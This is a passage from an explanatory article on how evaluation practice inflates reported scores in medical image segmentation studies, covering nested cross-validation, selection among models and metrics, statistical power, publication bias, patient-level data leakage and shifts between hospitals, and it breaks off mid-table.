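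3. Train a new model with that setting on all four parts.
4. Test it once on the part set aside.
5. Repeat the process with each of the other parts set aside, and average the test scores.

The patients who provide the reported scores have no influence on the settings of the model that they test. The price is computing time. With ten candidate settings and five inner folds, each round takes 50 training runs to choose the setting and one more to train the chosen model, so the full procedure takes 255. For a 3D segmentation network that trains for a day, this may be out of reach. (The nested scheme that Bates and colleagues proposed, described earlier, has a different purpose, which is to produce better confidence intervals.)

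In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) gave each artificial participant 50 random features and a meaningless label, so the true accuracy of any classifier was 50%. When they selected features and settings on all the data and then ran ordinary cross-validation, the estimated accuracy was above 50% at every sample size. The excess was largest in small samples but was still present with 1,000 participants. Nested cross-validation and a single test set put aside at the start both gave about 50% at all sizes from 20 to 1,000.

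They also repeated the experiment with features that did contain information. Properly measured accuracy rose with the sample size and levelled off at about 77% with roughly 700 participants. With fewer than 60 participants, ordinary cross-validation often gave 100%.

Selecting features on all the data caused most of the inflation, and tuning the settings caused much less. A segmentation network usually learns its features during training, with no separate selection step, so the inflation in segmentation studies may be smaller than in these simulations. But Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more where feature selection plays a smaller role.

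Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside the procedure. If the researcher sees a disappointing result, changes the network and runs everything again, that is a new selection that the procedure doesn't correct for. Nested cross-validation also adds no patients, so it doesn't make the average more precise. As with ordinary cross-validation, the result describes the procedure rather than any one model.

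### Choosing the metric, the split and the opponent

Reporting Dice, HD95 and several other metrics gives readers more information, but it also gives a method more chances to rank first on at least one of them. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 150 competitions in which rankings changed between variants of the same metric. A team that emphasises whichever metric favours its own method introduces the same kind of selection as picking the best of several models, and readers cannot correct for it unless they know which metric the team had planned to use.

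A team can also choose among different divisions of its patients into training and test sets. Suppose it has 50 patients and tries ten random divisions, each with 15 test patients. With σ = 12, the highest of the ten test averages will be about 4 points above the average for all 50 patients, provided the network is equally good whichever patients it trains on. Only the team knows how many divisions it tried. Reporting all ten would show how much the results vary, and cross-validation would remove the temptation to choose one favourable test set.

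Weak baselines also exaggerate improvements. Researchers often spend weeks adjusting their own network but run the competing method once with its default settings. Even if the two are equally good, the best of ten versions of the new network will score 2.1 points higher on average than the competitor's single run, under the assumptions above with ρ = 0.8. Poor tuning may also make the competitor perform worse, which adds a real difference to the one produced by chance. *Challenges in Deep Learning-Based Small Organ Segmentation* (Konrad, Popa and colleagues, 2025) shows outlines from a single network design under twelve different settings, ranging from accurate to complete failure. A larger test set would reduce the noise but would not remove the advantage over a badly tuned competitor.

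Authors can also compare their method with the wrong baseline. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point to research on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where neural networks did no better than support vector machines, a much older and simpler method. Comparing a network only with other networks would not have revealed this.

### How many claims of superiority could be false?

More than 80% of the segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023 claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 10% supported the claim with a significance test. To find out how likely these claims were to be wrong, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. For segmentation, they could calculate this probability from the 131 papers that had a separate test set of known size and average Dice scores for at least two methods.

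Their approach was Bayesian, which means that they treated the true averages as unknown quantities and calculated how probable different values were given the reported results. They defined the probability of a false claim as the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact as good as the first-ranked one, or better. If the first method leads by Δ on n test images, that probability is

F(−√n × Δ / s), where s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

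Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, r is the correlation between the scores, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the methods' scores on one image, and F is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The result cannot exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher.

Two methods are easier to compare when their scores are correlated, meaning that they succeed and fail on the same images. If one method leads by 1 Dice point on 62 images (the median lead and median test set size), and both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the probability of falsely claiming that it is better is 32% when the scores are uncorrelated. That probability falls to 21% if r is 0.67 and 7% if r is 0.9.

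Papers almost never report r, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from the 19 methods in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. The median correlation was 0.67, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.44 and 0.82. They estimated missing standard deviations from the average scores, using the fitted curve described earlier. On these assumptions, the probability of a false claim was above 5% in 53% of the segmentation papers and above 30% in 25% of them. For classification papers, the figures were 86% and 58%. The main conclusion held when they used the lower or upper quartile of the correlation instead of the median.

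The 53% is the share of papers whose results leave more than a 5% chance that the apparent winner is no better than the runner-up. Many of those winners may well be better, but the papers don't provide enough evidence to show it.

The true probabilities could also be higher than the calculated ones. The calculation does not correct the reported averages for selection on the test set or weak baselines. It also assumes that large differences between methods are as plausible as small ones. If most new methods are about as good as their predecessors, the probability that a small observed lead is due to luck is higher than the calculated value.

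Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a segmentation study needs a test set of about 620 images, ten times the median, to bring the probability below 5% for a lead of 0.01, or 1 Dice point. The required size depends on the task. With r = 0.67, their formula gives about 620 images if the standard deviations are 19 points, but about 260 if they are 12.

### Paired tests and statistical power

When two models are tested on the same patients, the right comparison uses each patient's difference in score. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of patients. It then calculates how often a ratio at least that far from zero would occur if the models were equally good. Variation between easy and hard patients largely cancels out. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 12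 points and the two sets correlate at 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of only 12 × √(2 × 0.2) = 7.6 points.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, for which the number of patients is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

where δ is the true difference. With s = 7.6, a difference of 5 points requires about 20 patients, 2 points about 110 and 1 point about 450. If the team tested each model on different patients, a difference of 1 point would require about 2,260 patients per model, five times as many as the paired design needs in total.

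These numbers are larger than those from the false-claim formula, even for the same correlation, because that formula starts from an observed lead. A planner starts from the true difference, and a true difference of 1 point will appear as less than 1 point in about half of all studies.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 15 patients and s = 7.6, the average difference must be about 4.2 points to be significant. If one model is truly 1 point better, fewer than one study in ten will find a significant difference, and those that do will typically report a gain at least four times the true one. Some will favour the worse model. A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore greatly overestimate the difference between the models, even though every test was carried out correctly.

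Gibson, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Designing image segmentation studies*, worked out the sample size from the behaviour of individual voxels. Their measure was the proportion of voxels labelled correctly, not the Dice score, so their figures do not carry over directly. The required number of images is roughly proportional to

f × ψ / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy, ψ is the proportion of voxels on which the two algorithms disagree, and f is a design factor. The design factor is larger when errors within an image tend to occur together and when images differ more from each other.

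The most useful part of the formula for planning is ψ, the proportion of voxels on which the two algorithms disagree. The same net gain in accuracy is harder to detect when the better algorithm introduces many new errors while correcting the other's, because the two then disagree on more voxels. For a 2-point gain in accuracy and a design factor of 0.05, Gibson and colleagues calculate that a study needs 21 images if the algorithms disagree on 2% of voxels and 198 if they disagree on 20%.

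They applied the formula to ten algorithms from a competition on outlining the prostate in MRI scans. Treating the differences observed on the competition's 30 test scans as the true ones, they calculated how many images a new study would need to detect each difference. The number ranged from 5 to 1.8 million across the 45 pairs of algorithms, and the largest numbers were for pairs with almost no difference between them. Thirty images would be enough for 25 of the pairs but too few for the other 20.

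In simulated studies with fewer than 10 images, the formula often predicted statistical power poorly, because the t-test assumes roughly normal differences and the actual differences were skewed. Gibson and colleagues advise against relying on the test with so few images.

Errors in the reference standard can also favour one algorithm over another. A graduate student made a second set of outlines for the prostate competition, and for 17 of the 45 pairs of algorithms, a study would have needed fewer images with these than with the experts' outlines. The student's errors happened to resemble the output of the more accurate algorithm, which made its advantage look larger than it was. The same could happen if experts produce the reference outlines by correcting the output of one of the models being compared.

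Some authors do discuss statistical power. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026), which tested on 31 malignant tumours, estimates a power of 50% to 60% to detect a difference of 2.5 Dice points, assuming that difference is half the standard deviation. That estimate fits a comparison of two separate groups. A paired test would have a power of about 75% if the standard deviation is that of the paired differences. In either case, a real difference of that size would often fail to reach significance, so a non-significant result from such a study is not evidence that two models are equally good.

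With a large enough test set, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore recommend testing whether the improvement exceeds a threshold the researchers consider meaningful, rather than whether it exceeds zero.

### Six models and nine images

Konrad and colleagues set out to find the best model for a very small dataset, but ended up studying whether such a dataset could show which model was best. They had nine stained sections of mouse carotid artery, cut 50 micrometres apart, and wanted to outline the blood channel and two layers of the artery wall. The nine sections probably varied much less than images from nine patients would. The team compared six models, including U-Net, a long-established network for medical images, SegFormer, a newer design, and MedSAM, a general-purpose segmentation model adapted to medicine. They searched for good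 settings in 1,000 training runs, then used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each image is used to test a model trained on the other eight.

| Model | Average Dice score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.821 | 0.764 to 0.869 |
| U-Net | 0.807 | 0.760 to 0.851 |
| MedSAM | 0.803 | 0.756 to 0.843 |
| SAM | 0.799 | 0.747 to 0.843 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.796 | 0.752 to 0.836 |
| MedSAM combined with U-Net | 0.735 | 0.700 to 0.772 |

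The top five models are within 2.5 Dice points of each other, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap alone is weak evidence against a real difference, because the models were tested on the same images and a paired comparison is more sensitive. But the rankings also changed from image to image. SegFormer ranked first on five of the nine images and U-Net and MedSAM on two each, while U-Net's rank varied between first and fifth.

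The combined model's results show how selecting the best run can exaggerate performance. The model produced the best single run in the search for settings, and a team that had stopped there could have declared it the winner. In cross-validation, it came last and was not among the top two on any image. Nine images were therefore enough to identify a model that trailed by at least 6 points, but not to rank five models with similar scores.

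Konrad and colleagues also ran a three-fold cross-validation and found no significant difference between the models, but this is weak evidence because a test based on three folds has hardly any power. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of averages for this experiment, one with SegFormer first and the other with DeepLabV3+ first, so the leave-one-out results are safer to rely on.

The team concludes that a single best model is a statistical illusion on such a small dataset. The data support a weaker claim, that one of the five models may well be better than the others but nine images are too few to show which. The team suggests choosing among such models by practical criteria, and favours SegFormer because it is similarly accurate with far fewer parameters. It also proposes repeating the comparison on subsets of larger public datasets to find how many images a stable ranking needs.

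### Publication, and why smaller studies report higher scores

Selection continues after a study is finished. Authors are less likely to submit a disappointing result, and journals are less likely to accept it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey of 410 widely downloaded computer science papers in which 97% of those that used significance tests reported a significant finding. Researchers' ideas are unlikely to work out that often.

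Publication bias has a stronger effect on small studies because their results vary more. Suppose many teams test models with a true average Dice score of 80, again with σ = 12, and only results above 80 are published. The published averages would be 2.5 points too high for studies with 15 patients and 1.2 points too high for studies with 60. Published scores would therefore decline as cohorts grew, even though all the models were equally good.

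Surveys of classification studies have found that reported accuracy falls as sample size grows. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in reported accuracy. Among the brain imaging studies alone, the correlation was −0.64. Varoquaux found the same tendency when he combined several reviews of brain imaging studies on a range of conditions. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found it again in 478 studies on the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, although later studies did better than earlier ones on large samples.

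Many small studies reported identifying depression from brain scans with an accuracy of 80% or more. But in a competition described by Flint and colleagues, 49 teams attempted this with scans from 2,240 people, and accuracy on a large independent test set was only 60% to 65%. A later study with 5,365 people, *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, reached about 62%. Adjusting the data for differences between the sites reduced accuracy to about 52%, barely better than guessing.

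Reported accuracy falls as sample size grows, even though more data should make a model better. Flint and colleagues tested whether small training sets or small test sets were responsible. When they trained classifiers on only 20 people and tested them on 300, accuracy ranged from 32% to 69%. Very high accuracies appeared only when the test set was small. Small test sets produced results that were too low just as often as results that were too high, so Flint and colleagues attribute the inflated accuracies in the literature to small test sets combined with publication bias.

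Faulty validation is another likely cause, as Vabalas and colleagues' experiments with random numbers show. Combining many studies does not remove this kind of error, as van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* about research on predicting how well depression treatments will work.

Small studies could also report higher scores because they include easier cases. A team that recruits 30 patients at one hospital can use a single scanner and a fixed protocol, and may exclude poor scans and unusual cases. In a study of 1,000 patients from many hospitals, the patients and scans will vary more. The small study's high score may then be correct for the patients it describes, and the error is in applying it to others. Varoquaux considers this explanation plausible but notes that very few studies have applied the same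 method to both a large mixed cohort and a small uniform one. In one such study, on autism, pooling data from several sites improved the predictions.

Flint and colleagues drew their small groups at random from one large dataset, so their experiment shows that extreme results can occur without uniform cohorts. It cannot show how much of the decline in published accuracy is due to chance and publication bias rather than easier patients.

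All of these surveys concern classification, and none compares Dice scores with cohort size. Segmentation researchers are just as tempted to report selectively, but the effect on their scores is probably smaller because, as explained earlier, average Dice scores usually vary less by chance than classification accuracies. Segmentation networks can also improve considerably with more training data, which would raise the scores of larger studies. Dice scores could therefore fall less than classification accuracies as cohorts grow, or even rise, but this would not make any individual small study more trustworthy.

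## How does patient data shared between training and testing inflate scores?

Data leakage means that information from test patients reaches the model during development. Choosing a model by its test scores is one form. A more direct form occurs when images of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set. The model's score can then be far higher than it would be on new patients. Unlike random error, leakage nearly always raises the score, and adding more slices does not reduce this bias.

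### Neighbouring slices are near copies

Many segmentation networks work on single slices, so teams often start by exporting every scan as 2D images. If they then divide the images at random (a slice-level split), neighbouring slices of one scan end up in both the training and test sets. CT slices are usually a few millimetres apart or less, and most organs and tumours change little over that distance. Slices can be much closer in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images tissue with light. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) shows two consecutive OCT slices of breast tissue only 0.018 mm apart. Such slices share both the visible structures and the noise.

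If 80% of the slices are randomly assigned to the training set, about 96% of the test slices have at least one immediate neighbour in it. The training set also includes the expert's outline of that neighbour. For a spherical tumour 30 mm across and slices 3 mm apart, copying the outline from the middle slice to the next one gives a Dice score of 0.98. Nearer the edge, copying the outline from the slice 9 mm off centre to the one 6 mm off centre still gives 0.86. A network that can match a test slice to a training patient and has memorised roughly where that patient's tumour was can therefore score well without having learned what tumours look like. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

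A slice-level split also stops the tuning set from working as the usual safeguard against memorisation. If the tuning slices come from the same patients as the training slices, the tuning score keeps rising as the network memorises those patients, and the team may keep the version that has memorised the most.

### The same network with slices mixed and cases kept apart

Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, measured the effect on segmentation directly. The dataset had 89 chest CT cases from three public collections, cut into 10,423 slices. The task was to mark ground-glass opacity (hazy patches in the lung), consolidation (denser areas where fluid or cells have replaced the air) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The original training code pooled all the slices and split them at random, which put slices from all 89 cases in both the training and test sets. Ivchenko made a second split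 by case, with 70 cases for training, 9 for tuning and 10 for testing.

The main comparison used the same feature pyramid network (FPN) and settings under both splits. Each version trained for 12 passes through the data, with three random seeds. Ivchenko also tried a U-Net and a more heavily tuned FPN.

| Model | Dice, slices mixed | Dice, cases kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| FPN, average of three seeds | 0.67 | 0.21 |
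| U-Net | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Tuned FPN, single run | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Keeping each case's slices entirely in either the training set or the test set lowered the FPN's score by 0.46. Changing the loss function or showing the network more slices with rare findings changed its score by at most 0.03 under either split. A team that compared such refinements without separating the cases would be comparing differences much smaller than the error in its scores.

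The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The three runs with different seeds repeat the training on the same patient split, so the second column depends on the same 10 test cases. One collection, PleThora, supplied 78 of the 89 cases. Its average over the three findings is almost exactly a third of the effusion score under both splits, which suggests that it contains outlines of pleural effusion only. If so, the scores for the other two findings come from at most 11 cases, perhaps two of them in the test set. The fall for effusion alone, from 0.74 to 0.30, is based on the most patients.

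Training was also short, and the score of 0.21 reflects a poor model as well as a test without shared patients. Tuning narrowed the gap from 0.46 to 0.33, and a stronger model might narrow it further. These are one author's results on one dataset, so the 0.46 gap is not a reliable correction for other papers' scores. The gap was smaller in the 16-patient coronary study, where Memon and colleagues report 0.87 for a slice-level split and 0.69 for a patient-level split.

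### What random labels prove

Classification research had found the same problem earlier. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained three networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using eight MRI slices per person. They ran nested cross-validation twice on each dataset, once splitting the data by person and once by slice. The ranges below cover the three networks.

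| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, ten random subsets | 34 each | 54–57% | 99% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The two rows with real OASIS labels show the effect of cohort size most clearly, because the disease and the scanner are the same in both. The slice-level split added about 30 percentage points with 200 people and 41 to 45 with 34. The smaller cohort gave the networks less to learn from, so their accuracy on new people fell, but recognizing people from the training set remained just as easy.

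For the last row, Yagis and colleagues randomly labelled each person "patient" or "healthy", so the true accuracy on new people was 50%, as in Vabalas and colleagues' simulations. The networks reached about 95% under the slice-level split. They could only have done this by recognising each person from the training slices and recalling that person's label. A slice-level score can therefore be nearly perfect even when a network has learned nothing about the disease. Networks trained on real labels may still learn about the disease while also memorising the people.

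The inflation also depends on how hard the task is. The PPMI data came from 200 people, but the gap was as large as in the small cohorts because the networks couldn't detect Parkinson's disease in new people at all. Tampu and colleagues found the same pattern in OCT images. A slice-level split raised accuracy from 93% to 98% on an easier task, separating cancerous from normal breast tissue, and from 60% to 90% on a harder one, classifying diseases of the retina. Yagis and colleagues add that their networks overfitted badly and that better training might have raised accuracy on new people and reduced the gap.

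### Other ways for patients to cross the split

Teams often enlarge a training set with rotated or distorted copies of each image, or repeat images of rare lesions to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of one image can end up in both the training and test sets. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) calls this a "late split", which teams can avoid by splitting before they copy any images.

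Splitting data by scan can still cause leakage, because repeat scans of one patient may end up in both training and testing. These scans show the same anatomy and often the same lesion. The same review cites a study of repeated brain scans in which splitting by image raised accuracy by 8 percentage points compared with splitting by person.

Patient overlap is harder to notice between public datasets, whose creators often reuse one another's scans. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) found the same CT studies in many abdominal collections. In one well-known case, the scans of all 20 patients in 3D-IRCADb, a French liver dataset, are also scans 28 to 47 in the training set of LiTS, a larger liver dataset. *Automated liver tissues delineation techniques* (2021) therefore warned against training on all of LiTS and testing on 3D-IRCADb.

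Researchers have continued to combine LiTS and 3D-IRCADb, which share scans. *HANS-Net* (2025) describes a liver model developed on 130 of the LiTS scans, with 3D-IRCADb used for "cross-dataset" validation. Unless the team removed the shared scans, most of the supposedly new patients were probably in the development data. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compares ways of adapting a model to unfamiliar images. It uses all 131 public LiTS training scans as the familiar data and 3D-IRCADb as the unfamiliar data.

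A dataset's official split can also leak data between the training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap between the two sets in one version of a retinal dataset with more than 14,500 downloads. Anyone who used that split in good faith had the same problem. Tampu and colleagues' network was 91% accurate on the official split but 67% accurate when they divided the same data properly.

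Preprocessing can leak information from test patients into training even when no image is in both sets. If a team calculates the average intensity of all its scans and uses it to standardise them, the test scans have influenced the training images. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* extends the warning to filling in missing values and to harmonisation, which adjusts for differences between scanners. Teams should calculate all these values from the training patients alone. Standardising each scan by its own intensities is safe because it uses nothing from other patients. Using an overall average probably inflates scores much less than putting slices from the same patient in both sets, since the average reveals little about any one patient.

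A newer form of leakage occurs through captions. Some segmentation models receive a caption with each image, such as "one small pink circle polyp". In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) found that in the colonoscopy and breast ultrasound benchmarks they studied, software had derived the word "small" from the expert's outline of the same test image. The model therefore received part of the answer during the test. They also studied chest X-rays with captions written by human annotators. Across all three types of image, one published model's score fell by 9 to 25 Dice points when the caption was empty.

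### Audits of brain tumour collections

Three studies from late 2026 examined public collections of brain tumour MRI slices. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 28.8% of the official test images in the Nickparvar collection, which is popular in research on classifying tumours, were nearly identical to a training image. In a second collection, SARTAJ, 22.3% of the test images were exact copies of training images. About 83% of SARTAJ is also in Nickparvar, so a model trained on Nickparvar and tested on SARTAJ is tested mostly on images it was trained on.

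Neither collection includes patient identifiers, but some of the images came from an older release that does. Vangala and colleagues matched 201 of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images to that release. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set. The older release has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 each, so a random split by image was almost certain to produce this overlap. The figure for the remaining test images is unknown because they have no patient identifiers.

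Removing the 460 duplicated test images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 0.9 points, averaged over nine networks. One possible explanation is that the remaining test images still shared patients with the training set. Vangala and colleagues suggest others, including that the duplicates were harder than average and that the networks had an easier shortcut than memorisation. The images of healthy brains came from a different source than those of tumours, and file properties such as image dimensions and compression settings were enough to tell the two groups apart with 95.9% balanced accuracy. A stable score after removing duplicates is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

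Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, retrained four networks on the older release, both with patients kept separate between training and testing and with patients mixed across the two. They found no exact duplicates, yet mixing the patients raised balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cut the apparent error rate by more than two-thirds. The gain was small compared with that in Yagis and colleagues' study, probably because networks already do well on new patients in this task. Li and Oluwadare could not determine whether the networks recognised individual patients or features that a patient's slices share, such as the scanner and the position of the tumour.

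The third audit, *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), included segmentation. It used BRISC2025, a collection of 6,000 slices without patient identifiers. Huang, Sun and colleagues built pairs of training sets, each with roughly 3,000 images. One set in each pair had no detectable near-duplicates of test images, while in the other, near-duplicates replaced more than 1,100 images. Over five seeds, the near-duplicates raised the average Dice score by 3.2 points when the network both outlined the tumour and classified its type, but by only 1.0 point when it just outlined the tumour.

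That is far less than the 46 points in the chest CT experiment, but Ivchenko separated the cases completely, while Huang and colleagues could remove only images that looked nearly identical. When they tried their search on another dataset where patient identities were known, it found just 5.8% of the pairs of slices from the same patient. Both of their training sets therefore probably still shared many patients with the test set.

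### Why small cohorts are especially exposed

A team with few patients has a strong reason to count slices rather than patients. Thirty patients sound like too few to train a neural network, but with 120 slices each they provide 3,600 images, which sounds adequate. A random 80/20 split of the slices gives 720 test images and lets the network train on slices from all 30 patients. Splitting by patient leaves 24 patients for training and 6 for testing, which looks worse in a paper and usually gives a lower score. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* identifies producing many images from small cohorts as a particular risk, and found that studies using slices or patches seldom reported a split by person.

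Cutting scans into many pieces does not leak patient data between training and testing if the patients are split first. *A Central-Vein-Sign-Aware Deep-Learning Pipeline* describes a brain MRI study with 49 usable scans, each from a different patient. The researchers first assigned 41 whole scans to training, then cut out 1,499 images of individual lesions and repeated some of them to balance the classes. No patient's images could therefore end up on both sides of the split, although the study had no separate test set.

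### How common is the fault?

No survey covers segmentation as a whole. The most useful count comes from *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI for images taken inside the heart's arteries. Only 16 of its 39 papers split their data by patient throughout. Of the 20 segmentation papers, only six did so, while five split by lesion, three by pullback (one continuous recording along an artery) and three by single image. The other three used mixed or unclear methods.

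The other 14 did not necessarily share patients between training and testing, because splitting by pullback also splits by patient if each patient has only one pullback. But Chen and colleagues had excluded 41 of 80 papers for poor documentation, so practice across the field may be worse.

Reviews of other kinds of imaging disagree widely. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, on dental X-rays, could confirm a patient-level split in only 4 of 16 publications. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain imaging studies at low risk of leakage. Part of the difference may come from the reviewers' standards, since some count a study as sound only if it states how it split the data and others rely on a general description. If a paper doesn't mention the level of its split, readers can't tell whether the data were split correctly.

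### Checks for readers and reviewers

The simplest check is to add up the patients in each set. A paper should report these numbers, and their total should equal the size of the cohort. In the original version of the chest CT dataset, the three sets contained 89, 88 and 89 cases, which is 266 from a cohort of 89. If a paper gives only slice counts, their proportions can suggest whether the data were split by patient. HANS-Net's 15,654 slices divide into 70.0%, 15.0% and 15.0%, and a split by patient rarely produces such round figures because patients have different numbers of slices.

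Published lists of the patient identifiers in each set allow a firmer check, because anyone can search them for patients who appear in more than one set. Released code shows whether the program split a list of patients or a list of image files, and whether it made augmented copies before or after the split. For studies that combine public datasets, a reviewer can look up where each dataset got its scans, which would have revealed the overlap between LiTS and 3D-IRCADb.

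Authors can also search for duplicate images. Comparing file fingerprints finds exact copies but misses images that someone has resized or saved again. To find those, Nataraj et al. and Vangala et al. shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels and flagged pairs with a correlation of about 0.98 or more. Nataraj et al. found that 20 of the 78 test images in a breast ultrasound benchmark nearly duplicated a training or tuning image, probably from the same patient.

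Perceptual hashes, which reduce an image to a short code that changes little when the image is resized, are popular but less dependable. With common settings, one hash flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection as duplicates, although the collection had none. Trying the search first on a collection known to have no duplicates would reveal such false alarms. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), which merged several abdominal CT datasets, used a 3D version of the method, followed by a visual check of the most similar scans.

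Another possible test for classification is to repeat the training with random labels, as Yagis and colleagues did. Tampu and colleagues tried to turn this test into an automatic detector, but it gave only a borderline signal on the dataset with 92% overlap, and they conclude that the method needs more research.

None of these searches can replace patient identifiers, because two slices from one patient may look quite different. When a dataset lacks identifiers, as BRISC2025 does, authors cannot show that the test patients are absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues therefore describe all their scores as estimates for slices and make no claim about patients.

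## Does accuracy at one hospital carry over to another?

A team can split its patients correctly and report a valid confidence interval, yet still learn little about how accurate its model will be at another hospital. This is because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the patients or images in the test and those the model is later used on. When researchers test a segmentation model at its original hospital and then at others, the Dice score sometimes barely changes and sometimes falls by half.

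### What differs between hospitals

The most obvious differences between hospitals are in their scanners and settings. MRI scanners vary in magnet strength, and CT scans vary in dose, slice thickness and the delay after a contrast injection. All of these change how a structure looks, but not always how well a model outlines it. *Automatic and standardized reporting of perioperative MRIs* found no significant differences between scanner manufacturers, field strengths or protocols in one cohort of 275 brain tumour scans. Yet the average Dice score was 82 in that cohort and 75 and 76 in two others, so the gap between cohorts probably had other causes as well.

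Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for outlining skin lesions that scored 0.90 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin. The model's average score at a clinic would therefore depend on the skin tones of the clinic's patients.

A model's average accuracy can change at a hospital that treats more advanced disease. Cavicchioli, Moglia and colleagues (2024), in *Main challenges on the curation of large scale datasets for pancreas segmentation*, cite a test of a segmentation model on patients with pancreatic cancer at a hospital in Shanghai. The model scored 0.73 after training on a public collection without pancreatic tumours and 0.83 after training on one with tumours. The second collection was also about five times as large, so the patient mix may be only part of the explanation.

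Doctors also draw reference outlines differently. Suppose a model has learned to reproduce one hospital's outlines perfectly, and it marks a lesion as a cube 10 voxels on a side, or 1,000 voxels. If the doctors at a second hospital draw every face one voxel further out, their outline contains 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 voxels. The model's Dice score there is 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,728), or 0.73 instead of 1. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which hospital draws the better outline.

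In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) inspected the reference outlines of 1,201 brain tumour patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). The errors included empty outlines and badly hand-drawn ones. In 43 cases, annotators had labelled blood as tumour, perhaps because both look bright on contrast-enhanced MRI.

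### How smaller lesions lower the average

A shift in lesion size can lower the average score even if the model does as well as before on lesions of each size. *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors* reports Dice scores by tumour size for 164 patients with tumours in the front of the chest. The last column of the table is for an invented second hospital that finds most tumours earlier.

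| Tumour size | Average Dice score | Share of patients in the study | Share at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 8 cm | 0.86 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 cm | 0.80 | 35% | 30% |
| Under 5 cm | 0.77 | 24% | 60% |
| **Overall Dice score** | | **0.82** | **0.79** |

The second hospital's average is 0.10 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.77 = 0.79. Anyone can do this calculation for their own hospital if a paper reports its scores by lesion size.

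The effect is much larger when a model fails on small lesions. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained models on CT scans of 103 patients with liver cancer and tested them on 118 patients from the public LiTS collection. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the LiTS patients. Below 5 mL, the models' average Dice scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

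The best model averaged 0.37 on LiTS. Given these figures, it must have averaged about 0.5 for patients with more than 5 mL of tumour. Its overall average would therefore also have been about 0.5 if LiTS had contained as few small tumours as the training data.

But size does not explain the whole drop. The same model scored 0.69 on its own hospital's patients, while even external patients with more than 50 mL of tumour averaged no more than 0.59. The training patients had all received a treatment that leaves an oily contrast agent in the tumour, making it look denser on CT, whereas most of the external patients were untreated.

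### The same model on internal and external patients

The table below shows four recent comparisons, including the liver study. *Prostate MR image segmentation using a multi-stage network approach* covers the prostate. *Cyst-X* (Pan, Durak and colleagues, 2025) outlines the pancreas on MRI scans, and *EffiSegNet* outlines cancerous and precancerous changes of the lip in photographs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

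| Study | Internal Dice score | External Dice score | External test |
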